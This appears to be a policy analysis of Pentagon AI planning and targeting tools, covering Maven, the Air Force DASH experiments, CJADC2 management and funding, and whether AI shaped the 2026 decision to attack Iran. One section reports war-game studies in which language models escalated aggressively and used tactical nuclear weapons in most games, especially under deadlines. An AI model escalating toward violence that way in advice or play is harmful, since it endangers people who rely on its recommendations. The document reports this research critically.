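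| Agent Network | Indo-Pacific, Southern and European Commands | Scans data and presents options | Launched as a project in June 2026 |
| Agent-based command | European Command | Not described in detail | In development |

General Randall Reed, the head of Transportation Command, made the strongest claim for tools in daily use. In DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026), he said AI lets his command give Strategic Command transport options sooner, so that it can develop its own plans faster. AI also helps predict when bad weather or rough seas will slow a route. He gave no figures, but software ought to do well at these tasks, since planners find out within days whether a ship was late.

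The Decision Advantage Environment, European Command's version of Maven, is in use, and Stanley calls it the gold standard for collaboration across staff directorates. There is no public evidence that it drafts or ranks campaign plans. Stanley described the next step as an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative, in which AI agents (programs that carry out a series of tasks on a user's behalf) would automate some of the command's processes. A June 2026 briefing by U.S. European Command (2026) lists "Agentic Command" among the duties of its senior enlisted leader, without explanation. The command's head, Grynkewich (2026), told the Senate that it was already using AI to design exercise plans, and that the exercise Jackal Stone 27 would use AI tools to test its response to a crisis.

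The Joint Sustainment Decision Tool has been described in more detail than the other pilots. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, and its partners awarded contracts of undisclosed value to Air Space Intelligence and Watchtower Labs, according to Defense Daily's *DIU, DoD Partners Make Awards For Proactive Logistics Decision Support Tools*. The request for proposals called for realistic courses of action and warnings of risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOD Seeks Proposals for Advanced Joint Sustainment Decision Tool*.

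In Federal News Network's *DoD building AI tools to predict, mitigate risks to sustainment supply chain* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel James Toomey of Northern Command described software meant to flag places where one disruption could stop several supply chains, and to recommend a way around them. A deployment plan has thousands of rows of data, and food, fuel and clothing each have their own supply chains. If several chains run through one port, a storm there can stop all of them, and people reading the rows separately may not notice the risk. Northern Command also wants a "sandbox", separate from live data, where planners can simulate losing a railway or port and see the effects. Toomey said AI could assess this in seconds, while a group with a spreadsheet would need days or weeks.

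He was comparing the time it took to get an answer, and the answers may not be equally good. But someone can check a recommendation to use another port by calling that port, so they would probably catch a wrong one early. He also had the usual complaints about a prototype, such as wanting functions that don't need "a 25-step click path".

Thunderforge was the most ambitious of the planning projects when the Defense Innovation Unit announced it in March 2025, with Scale AI as the main contractor. It was to draft operations plans and orders, run automated war games of candidate plans and compare their advantages and risks, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Breaking Defense (2025) added that it would handle information at several classification levels and use language models from Scale AI and Microsoft. MeriTalk reported that it would go to the other combatant commands if it met expectations.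 The U.S. Army's *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* mentions it among tools that simulate options for planners. There is no public account of how it performed, so it may be in daily use on a classified network or may have been absorbed into another project.

Agent Network is newer and wider in scope. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) defines it as agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The department's June launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, is mostly about targeting. Agents built on software from Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department stresses that commanders make every decision, and promises testing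 throughout development and fielding. The project has begun, but the announcement doesn't show that any commander has used Agent Network to choose a plan.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model can do only a fixed amount of computing for each token it writes, so it must go wrong on tasks that need more. This is a good reason not to have a model calculate the island's fuel by itself, but a weaker objection to an agent that passes the calculation to an ordinary program and reports the result. An intelligence security official in the same article raises the more practical problem that offices across the Pentagon are building their own agents and governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

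### Testing machine-made options

The best published evidence on the quality of machine-made options comes from the Air Force. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams build tools in about two weeks, and the Air Force then compares operators working with and without them. It held three sprints in 2025 at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. A larger event in May 2026, called MASH, linked the three functions that the sprints had tested separately.

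| Event | Task | People alone | Software or people with software | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, 2025 | Recommend what can be done about a target | Baseline | Seven times faster | On par with people |
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to a target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | On par by the official account, but some options unworkable |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Build a full course of action | About 19 minutes; 48% viable | Under a minute; best tool 97% viable | See viability figures |
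| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six taskings in the same time, by one captain's account | Not published |

Breaking Defense reported the results of DASH-1 in *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. DASH-2 had six company teams and one military team. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and officials said one change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 percent.

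If 70 percent of the 300 options are right, 90 are wrong, and nobody has marked which ones. Major General Robert Claude said the mistakes were subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives an example in which the software proposed infrared-guided weapons without properly accounting for the weather. Checking all 300 options at one minute each would take an officer five hours, so most officers will probably check only the top of a ranked list.

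DASH-3 had the most impressive result. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting ship. According to official figures in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took around 19 minutes to build a course of action and 48 percent of theirs were viable, compared with 97 percent for the best machine. The Air Force observed no hallucinations (facts invented by a model). One lieutenant described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions", a good start that needed work.

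Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the program, gave the caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers chose problems outside the operators' usual training and put the operators under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. Because the real systems and data are secret, everyone worked with unclassified substitutes and about 20 pages of briefing papers. People sometimes forgot what the papers said, while the software did not. The 48 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how an experienced staff would perform on its own equipment.

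The 97 percent is the best score among the tools tested, and the public accounts omit the other tools' scores and the number of plans judged. The winning company had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could read them. In a war, someone would have to repeat this work whenever the guidance changed. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

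Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan in the Air Force's model. If software did every step as well as the best DASH-3 tool did this one (97 percent), and the errors were independent, about 67 percent of finished plans would be free of mistakes (0.97^13). The other third would contain at least one, unless a person or a later step caught it.

MASH was the first chance to see how linked tools behave. Captain Adam Sochia said in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool it did five or six. The team had also had a week's practice by then, which would have made it somewhat faster even without the tool. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported that analysis of the data was still under way, and gave no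 error rate.

### From an airstrike to a theater

However well the tools did, these results are weak evidence of how they would handle the choice facing the commander at the strait. A judge in Las Vegas could check whether a missile had the range, a jammer covered the route and the tanker arrived in time. But a judge can't check in an afternoon whether rerouting the ships would have been wiser than striking the launchers, because that depends on how the other side responds over weeks, what allies will tolerate and what the President wants from the operation.

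Eisenhower's order to cross the English Channel in 1944 depended on hundreds of interrelated factors, as Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse (2025) point out in *Modernizing Military Decision-Making*, an essay about European Command. His planners could calculate the tides exactly, but they had to guess how long the Germans would keep divisions near Calais, waiting for another landing.

Cutting 19 minutes to one matters a great deal to a crew with aircraft in the air but makes little difference to a staff that has three weeks. A theater staff would gain more from software that speeds up the gathering of supply data, as Toomey described, or lets it war-game ten options instead of three.

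DASH also had no thinking opponent, at least in the published accounts, and operators simulated even the weather by hand. Automated war games like those planned for Thunderforge would have to include such an opponent.

### Language models in simulated crises

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) suggests how language models might behave as the opponent or as advisers. In the study, 214 national security experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and language models then played the same teams. The overall pattern of choices was similar, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. When the models simulated a discussion among the players, the players agreed with each other far too readily.

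Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a newer study, *AI Arms and Influence*, in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, choosing each turn from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. They rarely launched full strategic attacks, and none gave in to the other side. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline.

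Neither setup closely resembles the Pentagon's tools. The models acted as the leaders or their teams, with no officer to reject a move, while software such as the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool recommends a port. The players also knew, or could easily guess, that the war was fictional, and the models in Payne's study faced no real harm from a nuclear war. Newer models may also behave differently. The 95 percent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike.

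The studies are more relevant to automated war-gaming, where software may have to play the enemy. If the simulated enemy escalates in nearly every game, each limited option will appear to lead to a wider war, and a large first strike may look prudent. A simulated enemy that is too agreeable would make every option look safe. The finding about deadlines is also worrying, because staffs use these tools when they are short of time. The Pentagon hasn't disclosed which models, if any, play the enemy in its planning tools or how it checks their behavior.

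### How a ranking steers the choice

Toomey thinks software could make planning fairer. He told Federal News Network that officers who have put "blood, sweat and tears" into a course of action want it to win, and that AI can list the pros and cons without that attachment. He is right about the officers, but he goes too far when he speaks of getting results "without human bias", because people set the criteria the software uses to judge plans.

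The Institute for National Strategic Studies, at the National Defense University, describes decision-based AI as "structuring human judgment at speed". A ranked list structures an officer's judgment even when the officer is free to choose any option on it. In the strait example, suppose the staff or the software scores each option from 1 to 10 on three criteria. The scores are invented.

| | Wider strike | Limited strike | Reroute and wait |
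|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to ships removed | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Missiles kept for later | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Wider war avoided | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| **Total with weights of 60, 20 and 20 percent** | **6.4** | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| **Total with weights of 50, 25 and 25 percent** | 5.75 | **6.0** | 5.25 |
| **Total with equal weights** | 4.7 | 6.0 | **6.3** |

Each set of weights ranks a different plan first, even though the situation in the strait is the same. The weights express how much risk of a wider war the commander will accept in return for removing the threat. Major General John Cogbill of the 11th Airborne Division said at a 2026 Army conference that AI "cannot replace the command responsibility, the risk acceptance" (U.S. Army, *LANPAC 2026 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority*, 2026). If a contractor's engineer set the default weights months earlier, the engineer has in effect accepted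 the risk on the commander's behalf. This is a practical question because the Pentagon's 2024 requirement calls for software to select optimal courses of action.

Small scoring errors can also change the ranking. With weights of 50, 25 and 25, the limited strike leads the wider one by a quarter of a point, so scoring the wider strike 10 instead of 9 for removing the threat would put it first.

A tool can't recommend an option that was never on its list, whatever weights it uses. Software asked for ways to strike the launchers won't propose rerouting the ships, and three hundred ways to strike them can look like a thorough search. Omissions are harder to notice when tools are linked. In MASH, one tool recommended possible actions against a target, another ranked the capabilities for each action, and a third built full plans around the ranked pairs. If the first tool leaves out an action, the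 commander never sees a plan based on it. Ohlund wants to give commanders the "highest quality menu of decisions", but someone also has to know which options the tools left out.

Staffs have always been able to steer a commander this way, by presenting the plan they prefer between a reckless one and a weak one. But the commander can question a human planner about the options and usually knows that planner's habits.

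A displayed confidence score adds another kind of pressure. A 97 percent confidence score might mean that the aircraft have enough fuel, that the plan would destroy the launchers, or that the strait would stay open. In DASH-3, the 97 percent meant that experts judged the plans viable and tactically valid. Weather forecasters can check their percentages against how often it rains, but nobody can do the same for theater plans, because commanders carry out very few of them and never see how the rejected ones would have turned out.

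### What commanders can do

A commander can take the most useful step at no cost, by setting the criteria and rough weights during mission analysis, before the software has produced any options, and asking to see who changed them afterwards. It is much harder to be honest about how much risk is acceptable once the software has ranked one plan first.

The staff can then run the ranking with several sets of weights. If the limited strike stays near the top in all of them, as it does in the table, that consistency is a better reason to choose it than a single high score. If the order keeps changing, the commander knows the decision depends on a judgment about risk and can focus on that judgment.

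In the Air Force's tests, the software usually explained its ranking, one airman told ExecutiveGov. The explanations let an officer spot a weapon that won't work in fog, but they won't reveal an option missing from the list. To find missing options, a few planners could draft their own courses of action before they see the software's list, including one that doesn't use force. Commanders should also ask which options the software rejected and why, since a plan rejected for lack of fuel may become possible if another command lends two tankers.

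Commanders could refuse to consider any percentage until someone explains what it measures. Where the software predicts things that can be checked, such as arrival times and fuel use, the staff can record its forecasts and compare them with the results. An exercise such as Jackal Stone 27 would be a good place to test its other outputs, by giving the same crisis to two staffs, one with the tools and one without, and having officers who don't know which staff used the tools judge the plans.

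## Who manages, pays for and tests the tools

For most of CJADC2's history, nobody at the Pentagon has clearly been responsible for comparing a staff that has the tools with one that doesn't. That job would include organizing the test, paying for it and acting on the result.

### A concept without an owner

The cross-functional team's insistence that CJADC2 is not a system also meant it had no "established cost, schedule, and performance benchmarks". GAO points out that the Pentagon has often failed to build unified networks, so avoiding another giant system was sensible. But it also made delays harder to identify. When a fighter program slips by two years, Congress can question its manager, compare the cost with the estimate and cut the budget. CJADC2 had almost no public deadlines apart from the one for its minimum viable capability.

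The team, co-chaired by a Joint Staff officer and the CDAO, could recommend how to spend money, but the services had their own budgets and projects. The Army had Project Convergence, the Navy had Project Overmatch and the Air Force had the Advanced Battle Management System. If the Navy paid for a link that let Army missile batteries use Navy radars, the Army would get much of the benefit, so a Navy budget officer would have good reason to spend the money on repairing a ship instead. GAO warned that services short of money may favor their own capabilities over joint ones.

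GAO faulted the team's other main documents, including the 2022 strategy and the campaign plans for 2027 and 2030, for the same lack of guidance on spending and progress as the 2024 list of functions. Air Force officials and some combatant command officials said the documents hadn't changed how they thought about command and control. The Pentagon requested more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 activities in fiscal 2025.

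In April 2025 GAO recommended that the Secretary of Defense create a framework to guide spending and measure progress, find a way to share lessons from experiments and operations, and address the main obstacles, such as the classification rules. The Pentagon agreed to share lessons and address the obstacles. It agreed only in part to the framework, arguing that it already had capability portfolio management, a process for reviewing related programs as a group. GAO accepted that this process could largely serve the same purpose, but the Pentagon hadn't yet fully applied it to CJADC2.

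In July 2026, 15 months later, GAO's website still listed all three recommendations as open. An open status means GAO hadn't confirmed any action, so the Pentagon may have done work it hadn't shown the auditors.

The Air & Space Forces Association wanted a single person in charge of CJADC2. Its letter to the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Optimizing the Management Structure for the Development of CJADC2* (2026), compared the effort with Golden Dome, the planned missile shield. A four-star general runs Golden Dome, with a $175 billion budget and a deadline at the beginning of 2029, and reports directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. The head of the CDAO also reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, but now reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and has many duties besides CJADC2.

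The comparison is a little unfair to the CDAO. Golden Dome's manager mostly has to buy things, while a CJADC2 manager would have to persuade three military departments and the intelligence agencies to open their databases, and could not force them to with any amount of funding. Still, a manager with a deadline would have to say publicly which of them had refused.

### How Maven became the center

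Maven gained users while CJADC2 lacked an owner. Google, an early partner in Project Maven, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. From 2022 two agencies shared the work. According to CSIS, the CDAO paid for the Maven Smart System's licenses and managed its text functions, while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial images, produced the object recognition models. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of Palantir's 2024 contract from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

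On 9 March 2026, in the second week of the campaign against Iran, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. In his memo, which DefenseScoop obtained and reported on in *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, he told the NGA to hand administration and oversight of the system to a program office in the CDAO. The Army would manage the contracts.

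No one was in charge of CJADC2 as a whole, so Feinberg also told Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, to write a "CJADC2 Acceleration Plan" and assess whether the Pentagon needed a program manager with "clear accountability for results" for all of it. Maven might then move permanently into that manager's office.

The Pentagon normally states what it needs and then looks for a product, but here a popular product, Maven, was on its way to defining CJADC2. The team finished its list of 12 required functions only in October 2024, when Maven was already spreading through the commands. If Maven does eight of the 12 well, officials will be tempted to declare CJADC2 a success and forget the other four, which could easily be the ones involving allies.

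### The September deadline

Emelia Probasco of CSET called the transition timeline "aggressive" in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. Feinberg had given officials almost two dozen tasks, though he let Michael's directorate move the dates if a task would disrupt service to users. Northern Command expected no disruption, and Transportation Command called Maven "one of several tools" and had no concerns. Most of the other commands declined to comment or referred questions to the Pentagon.

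No public document confirms that the Pentagon met the deadline. In August the department appointed Colonel Molly Solsbury as Maven's program director. But eight weeks before the deadline, a Pentagon official said the department "is continuing to evaluate programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*. One option was an Enterprise Command and Control Program Office, which would combine Maven with the edge data mesh.

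Solsbury may have been director for less than four months. An anonymous source said in November that she no longer held the post, and the Pentagon wouldn't say who did (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). Savan Kong, formerly the Pentagon's chief experience officer, said, "Who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail." By November the CDAO had become the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported that the new name doesn't reflect a technical advance and that the Pentagon said existing programs would continue. The office's website now names only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy.

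Maven's change to a program of record is probably partly complete. The Pentagon has planned a budget for Maven through 2031, the main thing a program of record provides, but it hasn't shown that the permanent management exists. It also hasn't announced a program manager for CJADC2 as a whole.

Palantir said in 2024 that "Maven" was already a program of record, but it was referring to the NGA's program, which gained that status in 2023. The statement doesn't establish the status of the Maven Smart System, the software that Feinberg's order covers.

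### The money

The Pentagon pays for most of this through its Mission Command Applications budget program. The figures come from DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027*. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026.

| Fiscal year | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Over $103 million | Planned spending |
| 2026 | Over $240 million | Planned spending |
| 2027 | Over $2 billion | Requested from Congress |
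| 2028 to 2031 | Over $1.9 billion a year | Planned requests |

The 2027 request is more than eight times the 2026 figure and exceeds what the Pentagon requested for all CJADC2 activities in 2025. Over $1.5 billion of it would expand access to Maven under the "Joint Force AI-Enabled Headquarters" initiative. Another $60 million would pay for a browser-based virtual operations center for users with poor connections.

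The program as a whole pays for licenses, cloud computing, and engineers who connect new data sources and turn staff procedures into software. It also pays other companies to build applications that run on Maven. Officials have said little about the headquarters initiative, which gets most of the money, and a spokesperson declined to tell DefenseScoop more. The initiative seems to spend mainly on more access to software that headquarters already use, though its name sounds like a new kind of headquarters.

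The price is impossible to judge without knowing how many people the money would cover. The $1.5 billion comes to $30,000 each for the 50,000 users Stanley counted in May, or $3,000 each if it brought the total to 500,000. The one-year request also exceeds the $1.3 billion ceiling on the earlier contract, which was supposed to last until 2029. This may be one reason Feinberg moved the purchasing to an existing Army agreement.

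Congress had not approved the money by mid-November. The House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 on 24 June to advance its defense bill (Ripon Advance, *House appropriators pass Calvert’s FY 2027 defense spending bill*, 2026). The Senate's version (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense*, 2026) was still a committee draft on 15 November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

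The delay could matter a great deal for Mission Command Applications because the program is growing so fast. Under a stopgap law, it would get about $240 million a year instead of $2 billion. In 2025 the military operated under a stopgap for the entire year for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

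### Who tests the software

Congress created an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to check whether major weapons work in realistic conditions before the Pentagon buys them in quantity. This model suits Maven poorly because its software keeps changing. During one deployment, the XVIII Airborne Corps produced 62 software updates in ten months, or about one every five days. A traditional test report would soon be out of date. Software like this needs a fixed set of test cases that testers can rerun after every update.

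Feinberg promised that program-of-record status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards". Officials wrote in the 2027 budget documents that the funding would "establish" such standards. The word "establish" suggests that Maven didn't have a complete set in the spring of 2026, while commanders were using it in a war.

The Pentagon has published no test of the Maven Smart System as a whole. Public information includes the 2024 figure of about 60 percent for recognizing objects and various claims about how many targets a staff can process. Outsiders don't know how often Maven recommends an unsuitable weapon, how often its language model misreports a document, or what error rate would lead the Pentagon to switch a function off.

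Each function needs its own standard. Testers could measure the share of vehicles that the software fails to detect in rain, the share of suggested weapons that experts reject, and the error in supply forecasts, in days. The Pentagon could publish the pass marks and whether Maven met them without releasing the details.

Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office and closed the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to a Brennan Center for Justice report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The cuts come as the Pentagon plans to spend eight times as much on the software.

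Feinberg's memo also moved security authorization from the NGA to Michael's directorate, which oversees the office that runs Maven. An "authorizing official" there now decides whether the risk of connecting a system to the network is acceptable. One chain of command is responsible both for delivering the software quickly and for deciding whether it is secure enough to use. This avoids delays between agencies but removes an outside agency that might have refused authorization. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that there were probably "a lot of flaws" in the security because of the rush, but did not cite a specific one.

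A security review can't show whether Maven's output is true, and the need to check that is growing. Frank Whitworth, while head of the NGA, said that by June 2026 Maven would start sending combatant commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence. He said no humans would take part in producing or distributing it, and that he wanted to use it "for everything, not just targeting". It is not publicly known whether this started on time. Officials usually answer doubts about AI by pointing to the person who checks its work. For these reports, that person would be the reader, who may have no access to the original images.

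### Palantir and the dispute with Anthropic

Officials told GAO they worried that depending on one contractor could lead to "vendor lock", in which the Pentagon can't change suppliers without great cost or disruption. GAO has previously found that vendor lock can considerably raise the price of software licenses.

Sources differ on how much of Maven the government owns. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) described it as owned by the government and developed by Palantir. Stanley, whose office runs Maven, called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product", and the budget pays for licenses. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes the Smart System as "powered by the Palantir Platform". The government probably owns its data and some of what it has paid others to build, while Palantir probably owns the underlying software. If so, the Pentagon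 could take its data elsewhere but would have to rebuild much of what makes the data useful.

The CDAO's remedy, announced in May 2024, was Open DAGIR, a program that was supposed to combine government-owned infrastructure with applications that the Pentagon could license from competing companies. The 2027 request also includes money for other companies to build on Maven. These measures give the Pentagon a choice of applications, but they don't make it easier to replace the platform the applications run on.

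In 2026 the Pentagon found it hard to change even one part. Maven's language tools relied on Claude, made by Anthropic, the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. Palantir had announced a partnership with Anthropic in November 2024.

When the Pentagon and Anthropic renegotiated Anthropic's own contract, the Pentagon wanted to be allowed "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its existing restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a "Supply Chain Risk", a designation that requires its vendors to remove Claude from the products they use in Pentagon work. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic went to court and had mixed results by the spring.

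The dispute threatened only part of Maven, because the map, data feeds and object-detection models are separate from the language model. But staffs were using Claude through Maven in the war against Iran at the time, and the Pentagon had no replacement ready. "We were single-threaded on one vendor," Michael said. He explained that he couldn't simply turn on other models because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work, and he said this would never happen again. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to provide models on classified networks, though in the spring it was unclear which of them, if any, would run in Maven.

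Whichever side was right about the restrictions, the dispute points to a problem for commanders. A supplier's terms can limit what a headquarters does with its software, and commanders can lose a tool in the middle of a campaign because of a dispute in Washington. A replacement model may be better, but it will make different mistakes, so officers who have learned which of Claude's summaries to double-check would have to learn again, and testers would have to repeat their work.

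Palantir says its platform accepts models from several companies, so the language model was also much easier to replace than Palantir itself would be. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has since added more. Replacing Palantir would mean reconnecting all of them, rebuilding the workflows and retraining the users.

### One platform or several

Despite all this, the case for a single platform is strong. Stanley says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyze data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Analysts have one less place to retype a position each time a system is removed, and people need to learn the software only once. The whole Marine Corps has had access to Maven since 1 October 2026. Before that, only certain units could use it, and only on a secret network. A Marine officer who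 joins a combatant command's staff should now already know the software.

Probasco argues that the services put off training and maintenance until a program is official. She says this is why Maven lacked formal training and enough computing power. In her view, Maven didn't strictly need to become a program of record, but the services needed that status to prompt them to act.

But she also thinks Maven grew so well because it had "very little structure", and that it wouldn't have if the Pentagon had made it a program of record earlier. This is a good reason to worry about whatever should come after Maven. A small team with a better idea in 2028 will have to compete with a program that has a $1.9 billion annual budget and is already used by every headquarters.

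A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that if Palantir makes Maven "the platform of platforms", it "would lock them in for a decade". The official supports a single manager for CJADC2, so the objection is to relying on one supplier. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wants scrutiny of the close ties between Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, and the vice president. That is reasonable for a contract this large, but the Pentagon had already signed the first Maven contract under President Biden, and the software's popularity with its users explains much of its growth.

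The risk of shared errors gets less attention than the price. With several systems, a faulty update or a wrong record might show up as a difference between two screens. If all 11 commands use one system, they will all see the same mistake, with no differing display to reveal it.

These arguments apply to different parts of the software. A single map and a common way to access data are worth having, because a headquarters loses time whenever two maps differ for no good reason. When the software ranks targets or plans, differences are useful, and the Pentagon would do better to run two companies' tools on the same data and have officers examine the cases where the results differ. The money for outside applications could pay for this.

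It would also show how hard it is for the Pentagon to replace Palantir. If another company's tool can take over one function at one command within a few weeks, the concern is mostly price. If the switch takes a year, the Pentagon should know that before it commits to spending $1.9 billion a year through 2031.

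## How far the tools reach into national decisions

In May 2026 Stanley told Congress that the Maven Smart System provides a "single-pane-of-glass" for decision-makers, from operators in the field up to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the President. He put this under the heading "Unified Command from the White House to the Warfighter". This is the strongest public claim about how high the tools reach, but he gave no date or example and did not say what the President had looked at.

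### What the President might see

Maven could serve a president simply by being displayed in the Situation Room, which has large screens along one wall. During a campaign, somebody would naturally want a live map on them. The map would give the President current information, but it can also draw him into decisions that normally belong to people far below him. Lyndon Johnson chose bombing targets in North Vietnam over lunch at the White House, working from papers. A live map with a queue of targets beside it would make it much easier for a president to choose targets himself.

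A president could instead get a briefing that officers had prepared using Maven. He would then see what the Chairman or a combatant commander had selected, and someone in the room could tell him how old a figure was or how much to trust its source.

Maven would have the most influence if the President chose from plans that the software had drafted or ranked.

Stanley didn't separate these possibilities. His phrase usually refers to a shared display, so he probably meant that the White House could see the map or received briefings made from it. He didn't say that the President used Maven, and nothing in his testimony suggests that the President has chosen from options the software generated.

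### How Trump decided to attack Iran

The decision to begin Operation Epic Fury is the best available test of how far the tools reach into national decisions, because journalists have reconstructed it almost meeting by meeting. The fullest account is The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), which reprints New York Times reporting done for a book. The reporters relied on anonymous interviews, and the White House declined to comment.

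On 11 February Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, made his case for a joint campaign against Iran in the Situation Room, with the head of the Mossad intelligence service on the screen behind him. He argued that the campaign could destroy Iran's missile program within weeks and help bring down its government, which would be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz. "Sounds good to me," Trump replied.

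American intelligence analysts checked the pitch overnight and concluded that the United States could kill Iran's leaders and cripple its military, but that a popular uprising and a new government were unrealistic. Over the following days General Dan Caine, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned that a long campaign would drain stocks of missiles and interceptors, and that Iran might block the strait. Trump assumed that Iran would give in first.

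The last meeting, on 26 February, lasted about 90 minutes. Hegseth and Caine went through the sequence of attacks, and Trump asked each person for a view. Vice President JD Vance called the war a bad idea but said he would support it. According to the Associated Press timeline in Newsday, Trump sent the order from Air Force One at 3:38 p.m. the next day. That was 22 minutes before Caine's deadline.

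This account mentions no AI product, and neither do Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Ahead of strikes, Trump was told Iran attack is high risk*. They reported that briefers had described the operation as high-risk and high-reward, and that Admiral Cooper had flown to Washington on the 26th to join the discussions.

This is only weak evidence that AI played no part, because an official who describes a meeting to a reporter rarely mentions the software used to prepare the slides. The tools could have contributed to the overnight assessment, the munitions forecast or the sequence of attacks, but nobody has shown that they did.

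It is also hard to find a point where better software would have changed the outcome. Several advisers said Trump had effectively made up his mind weeks before the final meeting. He had been warned about the strait and discounted the warning, and a clearer display of the same risk would have had to overcome the same assumption. Axios' *Trump held Situation Room meeting on massive new Iran strikes* (2026) reports that by mid-July Cooper was accusing Iran of attacking seven commercial ships in a week, and US forces were coordinating the passage of ships through the strait.

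The planning group also left out the Director of National Intelligence and the two cabinet secretaries who would have to manage the disruption to oil supplies. Ynet's *How Trump's gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026) similarly described a pared-back National Security Council (the President's staff for coordinating foreign and military policy) that bypassed the usual planning between departments. Giving every headquarters the same operational picture does little for officials who are left out of the planning.

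A brief chance to hit one target did help set the date of the war. In late February the Americans and Israelis learned that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would meet other senior officials above ground and in daylight, and Netanyahu urged Trump to move fast. How the agencies learned of the meeting isn't public. But software like Maven is good at finding targets that move, and if it finds more of them, presidents will face more short-lived chances to strike.

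Later decisions on Iran left a similar public record. In July Trump discussed larger strikes with much the same circle of advisers. In late October Cooper briefed him on strike options (Al-Monitor, *CENTCOM chief briefs Trump on Iran strike options*, 2026), with Hegseth and Caine present (Ynet, *Trump receives rare Iran strike briefing as US weighs renewed war*, 2026). On 5 November Ravid reported in *Trump meets with national security team* (2026) that the President had said a decision was coming "soon". Cooper's staff had used Maven throughout the spring campaign, so his options may well have drawn on it, but it was Cooper, an admiral, who presented them to the President.

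### The five decisions

When beginning hostilities, a president can draw on warnings of enemy movements, current force positions and supply figures. Officers at the combatant commands see these directly, as do officers on the Joint Staff, which was among the first users under Maven's 2024 contract. Stanley's testimony is the only public evidence that the President does too. There is no public evidence that software has recommended for or against going to war.

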